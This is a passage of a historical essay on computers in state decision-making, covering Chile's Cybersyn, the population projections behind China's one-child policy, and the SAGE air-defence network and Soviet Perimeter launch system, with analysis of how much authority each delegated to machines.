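The figure measures connection "to some degree", as Medina puts it. A firm could count if it sent a few numbers by telex, even if no engineer had finished its model and its manager never acted on an alert. At five figures each, 100 firms would have sent about 500 numbers a day. If the limits were set so that a normal figure fell outside them one day in a hundred, there would have been about five false alarms a day. A central office could have managed that number, though each alarm would still have interrupted someone.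 The accounts by Medina and Shalizi do not include the actual rate of false alarms or the number of alerts that led a manager to fix anything.

Success in the strike also drove Flores and Beer apart. As a minister, Flores faced runaway inflation, a lack of foreign credit and the threat of a coup, and he came to doubt that technology could do much about them. Beer grew more ambitious, and by December 1972 he had redesigned the whole scheme to regulate distribution and consumption as well as production, with Cybersyn as only one of its inputs. Some colleagues found this politically unrealistic, and Espejo preferred to build models for solving particular economic problems.

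### Freedom or control?

In January 1973 the Chilean magazine *Ercilla* called the system Mr Beer's "big brother", and in February the right-wing *Qué Pasa* announced that the government was controlling people by computer. The British magazines *New Scientist* and *Science for People* accused the system of being over-centralised. The American computing expert Herb Grosch called the concept "beastly" in a letter to *New Scientist* and said he did not believe Beer's team could have built it in a few months on such primitive equipment.

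The charge of surveillance was exaggerated. Nobody could have watched the population with one borrowed mainframe that received about five numbers a day from each plant. But the critics had some grounds for concern. Officials could have used the absenteeism index to start looking for politically troublesome factories. Carlos Prats, the head of the armed forces, was interested in using the operations room for military purposes, and the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build similar systems.

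Beer answered that his design gave power away. In a lecture in February 1973 he said he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power". He argued that the recovery time left enterprises in almost complete control of their own operations, that workers should use the operations room, and that nobody was better qualified to model a factory than the people who worked in it. He also worked on a plan to put meters in a sample of homes, so that viewers could signal pleasure or displeasure during a politician's televised speech. The plan never went beyond a few prototypes.

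His reply fits the design better than it fits what happened. The engineers had instructions to build the factory models with workers' committees, but many talked down to the workers or dealt only with managers, and most workers never learned that the system existed. A team member who modelled the textile sector told Beer that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea. Managers accepted the work, he wrote, as long as it provided tools for "more effective traditional management". His account is stronger evidence of technocratic control than the press attacks, because he wanted the project to succeed.

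In April 1973 Beer warned that if officials adopted the tools without the new way of organising, the tools "could become instruments of oppression". Espejo, the project's director, writes in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that Beer wanted to help Chile leave its bureaucratic history behind and create a vibrant, modern society.

The same telex line and program could support either freedom or control, though both sides treated these as properties of the technology. A mill was protected by the rule that its manager heard about a problem first, but that rule depended on the staff in Santiago, who could drop it without any new equipment. Medina, in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, treats Cybersyn as an early case of regulation by algorithm, and the case suggests that the people who decide where an alert goes have at least as much power as those who write the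 program.

### The blockade and the coup

The United States tried to make Allende's government fail. It cut aid, blocked much of Chile's foreign credit, and funded opposition parties and media. American spare parts became hard to get, and machines stopped. Foreign currency was so short that the project was lucky to have the 400 stored telex machines. Computers, however, had been scarce before Allende took office, partly because of high import duties. In 1968 three American suppliers had fewer than 50 machines in the whole country. American hostility therefore probably hurt Cybersyn more by damaging the economy it was supposed to monitor than by denying it equipment. Officials alerted to a stopped machine could do little if they could not import the missing part.

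On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace. Medina does not know why, and Shalizi supposes that he wanted to be closer to the centre of the telex network. Three days later the armed forces bombed the palace and seized power, and Allende died there. Flores was in the building. Members of the team left CORFO carrying project documents. Gui Bonsiepe, who had led the design of the room, escaped over the Andes with more papers in his car, while the graphic designer Pepa Foncea burned books and documents that might have endangered her colleagues. Officers tried to understand the system, gave up, and dismantled the room.

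Less than eighteen months had passed since Cyberstride's first printout, and in that time the country had been through shortages, high inflation and two national strikes. Nobody can show that the system would have worked with faster data and all 400 firms connected, or that the delays would have lasted, since engineers later solved the problem of linking telex machines directly to computers. Shalizi guesses that a completed Cybersyn would have been what managers now call a dashboard, a display of indicators that raises an alert when one of them changes.

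He also calls it "nonsense" to describe Cybersyn as a decentralised planning system, and the design supports him. No component set a factory's output or divided scarce steel among its users, and CHECO would only have let officials compare policies. The completed system would have given the people making those choices better information, but they would still have had to make them.

Cybersyn also did not last long enough to face false reporting, the problem that defeated so much Soviet planning. Shalizi notes that Medina's book does not mention it. At MADEMSA, employees already used the production figures as a basis for bonuses, and the same practice had given Soviet managers a reason to distort theirs. If CORFO had begun to allocate supplies or judge interventors by these figures, Chilean managers would have had that reason too. Cybersyn's filter looked for sudden changes, so it would have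 missed a factory that had sent false figures from the first day.

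## China's population projections: a model that became policy

Between 1978 and 1980, a group of Chinese missile engineers treated the country's population as a system to control, projected it a century ahead by computer, and recommended a limit of one child per couple. The state began enforcing that limit nationwide in 1980. The engineers' model was simpler than Cybersyn's economic simulator but had much more influence. Chilean officials seem never to have used the simulator to make a decision. Scholars still disagree about whether the Chinese projections caused the policy or only justified it.

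### Missile engineers take up demography

The group's leader, Song Jian, had specialised in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target, while studying in Moscow. He was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser, according to a *Science* review excerpted in UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). During the Cultural Revolution, Red Guards persecuted social scientists, but military officials sent Song to a launch site in the Gobi Desert, away from the chaos. By the late 1970s, China had rocket scientists with computers, while its demographers were starting again almost from nothing.

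Song picked up the idea in Europe. The Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder wrote a 1973 paper called *Population planning; a distributed time optimal control problem*, according to FEE, an American free-market group. Olsder told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a 2024 article reprinted by Kanebridge News, that he met Song in the Netherlands in 1975 and again at a conference in Finland in 1978, where he talked about applying mathematical models to birth rates.

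The population researcher Liang Zhongtang, who argued against the one-child limit at the time, gives a Chinese account of the story in *The Background to the Formation of the One-Child Policy* (Liang 2009). He recalls Song's colleague Li Guangyuan telling him in December 1979 that Song had come home from Europe with a stack of papers on using control theory to forecast population, and had tossed them to Li.

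*Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) also says that Song's group was influenced by *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that warned of exhausted resources. A blog essay, *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*, disputes the connection, noting that the proceedings of the 1978 congress in Helsinki do not mention Song and that the book he cited, *Blueprint for Survival*, had nothing to do with the Club. The proceedings prove little, because people attend conferences without giving papers, and both Olsder and Li describe contacts in Europe that year. The point about the book is stronger, and Song could have brought home a technique from control theory without having studied the Club's models.

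### Births as the input

An engineer steering a missile adjusts an input, such as the angle of a fin, so that the output, the missile's course, ends at the target. In Song's version the input was births and the output was the total population. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the population by age.
2. Multiply the number of people at each age by the share who survive another year. This gives next year's number of people one year older.
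3. Multiply the number of women at each childbearing age by the birth rate at that age, and add up the babies.
4. Put the babies in as the new youngest group, and repeat for the next year, a hundred times.

The birth rates in step 3 depend on one number, the total fertility rate, which is how many children a woman would have over her life at current rates. Survival rates and the ages at which women have children change slowly, so the controller can choose only the fertility rate.

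In *On Stability Theory of Population Systems* (1981), Song showed that a population system has a critical fertility rate, which he put at 2.17 for China. The rate is slightly above two because some children die young and more boys are born than girls. If fertility stays above it, each generation is larger than the last and the population grows without limit, while lower fertility shrinks the population towards zero. *On stability theory of population systems and critical fertility rates* (1981) treats this as positive feedback, the opposite of how a thermostat works, because more children now mean more parents later.

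The engineer Wang Huanchen shared Song's view, calling population control a typical problem in systems engineering in *Systems Engineering and Population Control*. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who has studied the policy's origins for decades, told Marketplace (2010) that Song's formulas for missiles and for people were identical and only the inputs differed. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but the equations leave out important differences between steering a missile and steering a population. A missile responds to its fins within moments, while a cut in births takes about twenty years to change the number of mothers. The fertility rate is a control variable in the model, but in practice it resulted from the decisions of many millions of couples.

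### What constant fertility does to a forecast

China had about a billion people when Song's team calculated that, if women went on having three children each, the population would pass 3 billion by 2050 and reach 4.26 billion by 2080. The team also claimed that China's best population in about 2080 was 700 million or less, and that reaching that level would require a fertility rate closer to one child per woman than to two.

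A much smaller model gives nearly the same alarming figure. Suppose China in 1980 had 550 million people under 25, 300 million aged 25 to 49 and 150 million aged 50 to 74, which is roughly the right shape. Everyone lives to 75. Every 25 years each group moves up one place, the oldest group dies, and a new youngest group appears:

new youngest group = old youngest group × fertility / 2.17

At a fertility rate of 3, the youngest group in 2005 is 550 × 3 / 2.17 = 760 million. Adding the 550 million who have moved up a group and the 300 million now in the oldest group gives 1.61 billion. The table continues the calculation, with totals in billions.

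| Children per woman | 2005 | 2030 | 2055 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 throughout | 1.61 | 2.36 | 3.26 | 4.51 |
| 2.75 throughout | 1.55 | 2.13 | 2.70 | 3.42 |
| 2.17 throughout | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 2.5, then 1.8, then 1.5 | 1.48 | 1.71 | 1.52 | 1.14 |
| 1 throughout | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The first row ends close to Song's 4.26 billion, so his result depended on holding fertility at 3 children per woman for a century, not on sophisticated mathematics. Lowering the rate by a quarter of a child reduces the projected 2080 population by more than a billion, because the change compounds over four generations. A difference of that size was well within the uncertainty about the actual rate. Whyte and colleagues put it at 2.7 to 2.8 at the end of the 1970s, and Greenhalgh argues that nobody in China had reliable population data when Song made his forecasts.

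The fertility rate was not constant either. It had just fallen by more than half in ten years, from about six births per woman in 1970. A projection at constant fertility validly shows what would happen if nothing changed, but fertility was changing quickly. In the fourth row it keeps falling, though far more slowly, and the population peaks at about 1.7 billion.

The last row shows that the remedy would leave three people in five aged 50 or older in 2030. The program can calculate that share as easily as the total population, but a target of 700 million people gives it no weight. The choice of target affects the result, just as the value a planner assigns to tractors determines how many ploughs to make. Song's collaborator Tian Xueyuan, an economist, published an article on ageing in March 1980, so the group had at least considered the problem.

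### The road to the leadership

In November 1978 the organisers of a national conference on population theory in Beijing let Li Guangyuan listen but not take part, because they saw little reason for missile engineers to be there. At the next conference, in Chengdu in December 1979, Li told the delegates that his computer could print a forecast for a hundred years, or any other period, in under an hour. Liang, who was there, says Li won over the whole room. *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026) reports that Song and Li presented six scenarios. Li Xiuzhen, deputy head of the government's birth-planning group, sat on the platform looking delighted.

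On 14 February 1980 the main Beijing newspapers carried a news agency report on the projections. Three weeks later *People's Daily* published an article by Song, Li, Tian and a fourth colleague. Qian Xuesen had also written to Chen Muhua, the vice-premier in charge of birth planning. The Party leadership commissioned a series of meetings on population that year, and Tian drafted the report of them. On 25 September the Central Committee published an open letter to members of the Party and its youth league, which marked the formal start of the one-child policy.

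The computer never rose above level 2 on the delegation scale. It printed several population projections, and officials could choose one or none. Even level 2 overstates its role, since Song's team chose the fertility rates and the ideal population. The state enforced the policy, and in 1983 alone, according to Whyte and colleagues, Chinese clinics carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. A level 2 system can therefore do as much harm as one that acts alone, if the government that accepts its proposal has enough power over people.

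### Cause or justification?

Greenhalgh argues that the model was decisive. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she writes that Song used the resources and self-confidence of defence science to redefine China's population problem and persuaded the leaders that one child for all was "the only way out". She credits his forecasts with breaking a political deadlock. The publisher's summary of her later book, *Just One Child* (2008), says that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" policymaking. Guo and colleagues largely agree, calling the scientists' intervention a "pivotal catalyst".

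Liang bases his reply on the order of events. In February 1978 the prime minister, Hua Guofeng, promised to bring population growth below 1 per cent a year within three years. Chen Muhua's group met in June to work out how, and that October the Central Committee circulated the group's formula of "best one, at most two" children. In January 1979 a national meeting of birth-planning officials called for economic penalties on second children. Officials changed their statistical forms that year to count couples who had pledged to stop at one. By 18 December Chen was telling officials that the formula no longer included "at most two". Liang is convinced by letters from February 1980 that she did not know of Song's work until then. He concludes that the forecasts appeared after the policy was already under way.

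Liang also points out that Song and others later used the 1982 census to project a population of only 1.06 billion in 2000 under a one-child rule. The official target was 1.2 billion, which left room for farmers to have two children. The census came too late to affect the 1980 decision, but the government did not revise the rule to fit the better numbers once it had them, which suggests that the projections didn't really determine the policy. The rural exceptions of 1984 came after resistance in the villages.

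The dates seem enough to show that Song did not originate the one-child limit, but they are weaker evidence that he made no difference. By Liang's own account, Chen's deputy heard the forecasts in December 1979, so they could have reached Chen's office before February. Liang also notes that the 1978 formula took about four months to go from a meeting to an official document, which he reads as a possible sign of disagreement or hesitation at the top. If some leaders were hesitating, a forecast of four billion people would have helped the others make their case.

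Yi Fuxian, a scientist in Wisconsin and a long-standing critic of the policy, takes this middle position in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). He writes that Chen proposed the limit in 1979 with backing from the senior leaders Chen Yun and Deng Xiaoping, and that they decided to implement it only after Song and Tian's warning. Whyte and colleagues lean towards Liang, calling the projections a "scientific-sounding justification" for something the leadership was considering by 1978, but they accept that the record of the decision is still unclear. At most, I would credit the model with helping to turn a strong preference for one child into a nationwide rule with few exceptions. Minutes of the leaders' discussions in the spring and summer of 1980 might settle the matter.

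Whichever side is right, Song had an easier task than Glushkov, because OGAS would have exposed the ministries' figures and taken over part of their work, while Song's forecasts exposed nobody in the government and gave the birth-planning offices a reason to grow.

### The aim of catching up

*Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (Greenhalgh, 2003) describes the policy as an attempt to engineer "national wealth, power, and global standing". This motive predated Song's forecasts. In August 1979 Chen Muhua published an article in *People's Daily* arguing that China had to control its population to achieve the "four modernisations", the programme for catching up in agriculture, industry, defence and science.

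The reasoning consisted mostly of dividing planned output by population. The Party's 1982 congress report, reprinted in Beijing Review's *II. Bring About an All-Round Upsurge of the Socialist Economy* (2011), set the goal of raising yearly output from 710 billion yuan in 1980 to about 2,800 billion in 2000. That would be about 2,330 yuan each for 1.2 billion people, or about 1,870 each for 1.5 billion. The calculation assumes that extra people add nothing to output. This was roughly right up to 2000, when anyone born after 1980 would still be under 20, but it makes little sense over a century, because those children would grow up and work for decades.

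The goal of catching up in income per head made China's leaders impatient, but they did not face the kind of competitive pressure that applied to Soviet computing. No rival was steering its population by computer, and they had no reason to fear that one would. They came to use computer projections because scientists they trusted had a computer.

### How the forecasts look now

Song's projection of 4.26 billion assumed that fertility would stay at three children per woman, so the actual population does not show that it was wrong. The mistake was to treat it as the likely future without the one-child policy. Yi (Taipei Times, 2023) estimates that with no official restrictions at all the population would have peaked at about 1.6 billion. Whyte and colleagues calculate that at least 70 per cent of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy, during the earlier campaign for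 later marriage and fewer births. That campaign was also coercive, so the fall was not entirely voluntary, but Guo and colleagues cite two studies that attribute only about 30 to 50 per cent of the 1970s decline to it.

Some specialists distrusted long forecasts even then. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz wrote in *Global Prospects for Population Growth and Distribution* (1982) that the techniques of the time could not accurately estimate future populations, and that every method in use extrapolated from past trends.

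Song defended his work in 2010, writing that China had defused a "population explosion" and estimating that its population would not start to shrink until after 2035. The population started shrinking in 2022. Caixin Global (2026) reports 7.92 million births in 2025 and a fertility rate below one child per woman. That rate is about what Song had recommended, but the government now pays parents to have children. Scientific American's *China's Population Could Shrink to Half by 2100* cites a United Nations projection of 770 million people in 2100. Many commentators now treat that projection as a coming crisis, though it is close to the total Song's team considered ideal.

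The government long claimed that the policy had prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced the figure to a study that drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. The line gave 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998, while the average was 22.0 in 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory programme. The study estimated that 338 million births had been prevented since 1970. Officials later moved the starting date to 1980 and rounded the number up. Their measure of the policy's success therefore rested on much the same assumption as the forecast that had helped win support for the policy, that Chinese families would hardly have changed without state intervention.

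## Documents and interviews: what Cold War command systems could decide

Song Jian's computer printed forecasts for a century ahead, and officials had months to act on them. An officer defending a city against bombers had a few hours at most, and leaders facing a missile attack had less than half an hour. Because time was so short, both superpowers gave computers a larger role in military command than planners ever gave them in the economy. The United States began with SAGE, a network that tracked bombers and steered fighters towards them. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, which could pass on a launch order after an attack had killed the leadership.

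American engineers published detailed descriptions of SAGE. Outsiders know about Perimeter mostly from a few Soviet papers and from interviews with retired officers and designers, who contradicted each other on whether a machine could order a nuclear strike on its own.

### SAGE: from radar to interceptor

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. The US Air Force asked a committee under George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to examine the country's air defences. Operators were still watching radar screens, reading out positions by telephone and plotting them by hand. Bombers could also avoid detection by flying low, because radar beams travel in nearly straight lines while the earth curves away. Detecting them would take many small radars, which would send more reports than people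 with telephones could combine. Valley's committee proposed sending the reports to a computer.

Hardly any computer of the time could keep up with events as they happened, but MIT's Whirlwind could. Jay Forrester's group had begun it as a flight simulator for the Navy, and in 1951 it guided one aircraft to intercept another. The Air Force then paid for a national network, SAGE. IBM built its computers, each of which had about 50,000 vacuum tubes and carried out about 75,000 instructions a second. A decade later, the Moskvich car works in Moscow was still using a computer less than a tenth as fast. The first SAGE centre opened in New Jersey in July 1958, and more than twenty followed.

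An interception went through five stages:

1. Radar stations turned each echo into numbers for distance and direction and sent them down telephone lines.
2. The computer matched each report to the aircraft it was already following, and worked out course and speed.
3. It compared each track with the flight plans that pilots had filed. Officers examined any track that matched none of them and decided whether to call it hostile.
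4. For a hostile track, the computer calculated which fighters could reach the aircraft, and where.
5. A weapons officer picked one, and the computer sent it steering instructions by radio.

The fourth stage involved the sort of arithmetic that people do slowly. Suppose a bomber is 200 kilometres due north of a fighter base and flying east at 15 kilometres a minute, while the fighter can fly at 25. A fighter that heads for the bomber's present position will arrive behind it. The two meet after t minutes if

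200² + (15t)² = (25t)²

which gives t = 10. The fighter should therefore fly 250 kilometres to a point 150 kilometres east of where the bomber is now. If the bomber turns, the answer changes. A good controller could keep re-estimating it for one pair of aircraft, and the computer could do it for many pairs at once.

### What SAGE left to people

SAGE stood for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, and the system was only partly automatic. Tracking was at level 4 of the delegation scale, because the computer followed aircraft on its own and an operator could correct it by pointing a light gun, a pistol-shaped sensor, at the screen. Identification and the choice of weapon were at level 2, because the computer made suggestions and an officer decided. Steering was at level 4 in the later fighters, which fed the computer's instructions straight into an autopilot that the pilot could switch off. For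 the attack, the pilot found the target on the fighter's own radar and decided whether to fire.

The Bomarc, an unmanned winged missile that joined the network in 1959, had no pilot who might notice that a supposed bomber was an airliner off course. Once an officer ordered the launch, SAGE steered the missile towards the target, and the missile's own radar guided it the rest of the way. Identifying the target correctly depended on the officer who had called the track hostile after seeing only a symbol on a screen.

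Estimates of SAGE's total cost usually run from 8 to 12 billion dollars in 1960s money, more than the wartime atomic bomb project even after adjusting for inflation. SAGE never faced a real raid. In the large Sky Shield exercises of the early 1960s, many bombers posing as attackers got through by flying low or jamming the radars. The centres were also easy targets because they stood above ground, several of them on bomber bases that the Soviet Union would have attacked first.

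The larger problem was that SAGE could not stop missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, eleven months before the first centre opened. A bomber flying at 15 kilometres a minute takes 27 minutes to cross the last 400 kilometres to its target, while a warhead falling at 7 kilometres a second takes less than a minute. The Air Force had no weapon that could intercept a warhead, and it kept SAGE running against bombers alone until the early 1980s.

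Missiles also removed a safeguard, because commanders could call back bombers sent out on a false warning, but not missiles. A study for the US National Security Council from around 1960, in a collection of declassified papers from the National Security Archive (2019), called it "essential" to avoid firing missiles on a false warning and questioned whether American doctrine would allow a launch based on warning data alone. The new radars would give about fifteen minutes' notice, so a leader had less time than an air defence officer to make a larger and irreversible decision.

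### The Soviet launch procedure

Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, gives the clearest account of how Soviet leaders would have made that decision in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). He relies largely on a book by Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Strategic Rocket Forces, and on an interview with Gennady Khromov, an official who had worked on strategic weapons.

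The procedure goes back to a dispute of the late 1960s, in which rival missile designers argued for different strategies. A government commission chose retaliation after absorbing an attack. The government also considered launch on warning, which means firing on warning data alone, before any enemy warhead explodes. It rejected this option because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and because Soviet radars stood on Soviet territory and would have detected incoming warheads late. Later satellites added little time for a decision. The designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

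Podvig describes a sequence that moves from alarm to launch in six steps:

1. In peacetime, the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order, even a genuine one.
2. Satellites or radars detect missiles, and the system raises an alarm with a threat level, such as "a single target" or "a massive launch". Early-warning officers assess the alarm and pass it to the General Staff, the military high command. The most serious alarms may go up automatically, with the officers' assessment following.
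3. The General Staff's duty officer sets up a conference call on a secure network named Kavkaz. It probably includes the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
4. If they agree, they send the preliminary command from portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases". This makes it possible to transmit a launch order but launches nothing.
5. The General Staff waits for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
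6. The leaders may then order a launch. They may also decide against one, for example if a single missile looks like an accident.

No outsider knows exactly who had to join the call, but Podvig considers it almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone. Computers were at level 1 for the launch decision. They may have been at a higher level for the alarm, by sending it up the chain of command before any officer had judged it.

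The preliminary command makes a launch possible without ordering one. Leaders who hear an alarm can send it and put off the irreversible decision to launch until they have better evidence than a computer's signal. Podvig notes that the threshold for sending the command was therefore not prohibitively high. Leaders could have faced such an alarm in September 1983, when satellites reported missiles that did not exist.

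### Would the leaders have waited?

Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Rocket Forces who had been in charge of their control systems, described a less patient approach. In 1992 he told an American interviewer that the aim was to launch as soon as the system detected enemy launches. He believed his service had achieved this. The interview is in *Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts*, a volume of testimony that a contractor collected for the Pentagon.

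According to Korobushin, Soviet satellites could see an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but the military did not consider it confirmed until radars had measured the missiles' paths, about 14 minutes before the first warheads landed. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and missiles needed about 60 seconds to get ready. If the leaders had spent ten minutes deciding, the Soviet missiles would still have launched almost three minutes before impact.

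*Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book Podvig edited in 2001, comes closer to this view than his later paper does. Its chapter *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes detected missile launches as the sign that an attack has begun.

Korobushin was describing what the equipment could do and Podvig what the procedure called for, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed launch on warning, but thinks using it that way would have been extremely risky for the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s the military moved towards launching while an attack was under way, and hardened its missiles so that they could fly even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. The short times Korobushin gave would have been just as useful for launching during an attack.

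Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister whose doubts had hurt OGAS, forbade even discussing launch on warning. According to a general who was at a 1972 exercise, Brezhnev trembled when officers asked him to press a button, and asked the defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. These accounts make a hasty launch seem less likely, though they do not prove what either man would have done in a real attack.

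### Perimeter and its conditions

Leaders who wait for explosions before acting may be killed by the first ones. According to an interview about the system in Daily Kos (2009), Soviet leaders began to fear such a "decapitation" in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. In the same years the KGB was developing a computer program to predict an American attack. Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the Central Committee's defence department and joined in Korobushin's interview, said that Pershings could reach Moscow but not most Soviet missile sites, and concluded that the leadership was their only possible target.

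Perimeter was designed to get the launch order through even if an attack had destroyed every command post and cable along the way. Its command missiles carried radio transmitters and stood in silos that Korobushin said could withstand more than twice the pressure that ordinary Soviet silos could. Once launched, they would fly over the country and send the order directly to individual silos.

The Soviet Union tested the idea on 13 November 1984. According to "Russia's Doomsday Weapons" (1993), a *New York Times* article by the former American missile launch officer Bruce Blair, the General Staff sent a message from a mock war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station launched a communications rocket from Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order to a heavy missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka.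 American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing unusual in them.

The test showed that a radio order could launch a distant missile without its local crew. It did not settle who, or what, would send the order in a war. In Podvig's account a reserve command post could do so only if three things were true:

- the leaders had already sent the preliminary command;
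- nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory;
- the post had established the loss of the leadership and of the General Staff's central command post.

Requiring all three conditions rules out many accidents. An earthquake or a broken cable could not cause a launch in peacetime, because nobody would have sent the preliminary command. But suppose the leaders send it during a crisis, and then one stray missile destroys Moscow. All three conditions are now met. If the leaders had survived, they might have taken a single explosion for an accident, but nobody at the reserve post can ask them. A great deal then depends on whether the post has officers who can stop and think, or a machine that only checks the conditions.

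### Was there a doomsday machine?

Blair believed the system was mostly automated. He wrote that once the General Staff had activated it, sensors would detect the explosions and the loss of communications, and the system would then form the launch order itself. A small team would carry out "certain mechanical procedures". His sources were Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials who confirmed key details. The Independent reported that other specialists considered his theory unlikely but by no means impossible.

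In interviews for the Pentagon study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) asked several former Soviet officials about the automatic trigger, which some of them called the Dead Hand.

| Witness | Former post | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Rocket Forces, in charge of control systems | In place in 1992, but switched on only in a crisis |
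| Vitalii Kataev | Central Committee defence department | Deployed, for use only in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of the main missile research institute | He and his staff designed it; the chief of the General Staff rejected it |
| Andrian Danilevich | Retired colonel general | Explored, then halted as too dangerous and unreliable |

The witnesses split evenly, but their testimony does not carry equal weight. The interviewers tried to question people separately, but Kataev took part in Korobushin's interview, so the two men who said the trigger existed are not independent witnesses. Surikov had the most reason to claim that the Soviet Union had built his design, but he said it "was never realized". He also said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had turned it down on the advice of Korobushin, who later told the Americans that it was ready for use. Korobushin brought it up to argue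 that an American strike at the leadership would have been futile, and he may have wanted to sound formidable, though that is only a guess. The surviving records of both interviews are summaries from notes.

An internal Soviet paper from 1985 is more convincing. In it, Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee's Military Industry Department, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory strike system had not received adequate attention (Podvig, *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, 2006). Belyakov wanted the system and was writing in secret to colleagues, so he had no reason to pretend that it did not exist. The paper does not rule out a later change, but Podvig concludes from this evidence that the idea lacked enough support among the leaders and that the command system never operated automatically. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

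That conclusion seems right, but Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the officers in the reserve post would have had. If they had orders to launch whenever the three conditions held, and obeyed without question, the result would hardly differ from Blair's machine. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who wrote about Perimeter for *Wired*, told KPBS radio that the system would first try to reach the military leadership and would shut off if anyone answered. Otherwise the power to launch would pass to "some junior official in a bunker". This official's approval would formally make the system level 3, but nobody can know how independent that approval would have been.

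Belyakov's proposal was stranger than either version. Leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis, from the top levels of command, "with a notification to the adversary". People would still have made a choice, but in advance, leaving everything after it to level 5. By Danilevich's account, the generals rejected the trigger because it might launch missiles when it shouldn't. Their motive had little in common with that of the ministers who resisted OGAS.

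### Did Perimeter make leaders less hasty?

Thompson argues that Perimeter made the world safer. In his view, the Soviet Union built it to restrain its own leaders, who might have only about ten minutes to judge an alarm that could turn out to be a flock of geese. If they knew that somebody could still strike back after their deaths, they could wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

A small calculation shows the logic. Let p be the probability, in the leaders' minds, that an alarm is real. If they fire and the alarm is false, they have started a nuclear war by mistake, at a cost C. If they wait and the alarm is real, they may lose the ability to retaliate, at a cost V. Firing at once makes sense to them only if

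p × V > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + V)

If the two losses weigh the same, leaders would fire as soon as they thought the alarm more likely real than false. If a reliable backup reduces V to a tenth of C, they would have to be about 91 per cent sure. If waiting would lose them nothing, they would never fire on warning alone. These weights are invented, but a more reliable backup would raise the certainty leaders need whatever the weights.

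The interviewer, Guy Raz, asked why the Soviet Union had kept Perimeter secret if it was supposed to deter an attack. The Soviet Union did not tell even its own arms negotiators, according to one of them, Yuli Kvitsinsky, in a passage from Thompson's article reprinted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2009). Thompson replied that secrecy was a Soviet habit, that the Americans might have tried to disable a system they knew about, and that a system meant to calm the Kremlin did not need the Americans to know about it. The last reply is sound but incomplete, because Perimeter could have deterred Washington as well, and the Soviet Union gave up that benefit by keeping it secret.

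A more serious weakness is that no document or witness in these accounts describes a Soviet leader deciding to wait because Perimeter existed. The preliminary command already let leaders put off the final decision, so Perimeter added only the assurance that the decision could still be made if they died. Perimeter may also have made them more willing to send the preliminary command, which removed the physical block on launching. Blair warned that the risk of an accidental launch, though impossible to measure, clearly rises in a crisis.

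### American plans to launch on warning

The United States also worried about decapitation, but it delegated authority to people. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, senior commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are nearly the same as Perimeter's. The United States also kept a command post in the air for most of the Cold War, and the Soviet Union knew about it. Korobushin said that the American flying command centres had prompted the Soviet Union to develop "a similar but better system" in 1977, which is a fairly clear case of competitive pressure.

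The Americans also went further than the Soviet Union in planning to fire before the first warhead landed. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told a senator in 1961 that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess a warning, confer with the president and launch part of the force. But according to a witness, he later told a general that the country would never launch on warning while he held office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles, rather than the 1,000 he eventually settled on, to make sure enough survived.

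Pressure for an option to fire on warning grew as Soviet missiles became more numerous and accurate. Planners at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, considered such a doctrine in 1968. They called it the best military answer to one kind of Soviet attack but politically unacceptable. In 1970 Harold Brown, later defence secretary, argued that the mere possibility of this response would make a Soviet attack on the Minuteman silos risky. Others valued the uncertainty, including the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, who said at a meeting in 1975 that it was no disadvantage "if we appear irrational to the Soviets in this regard".

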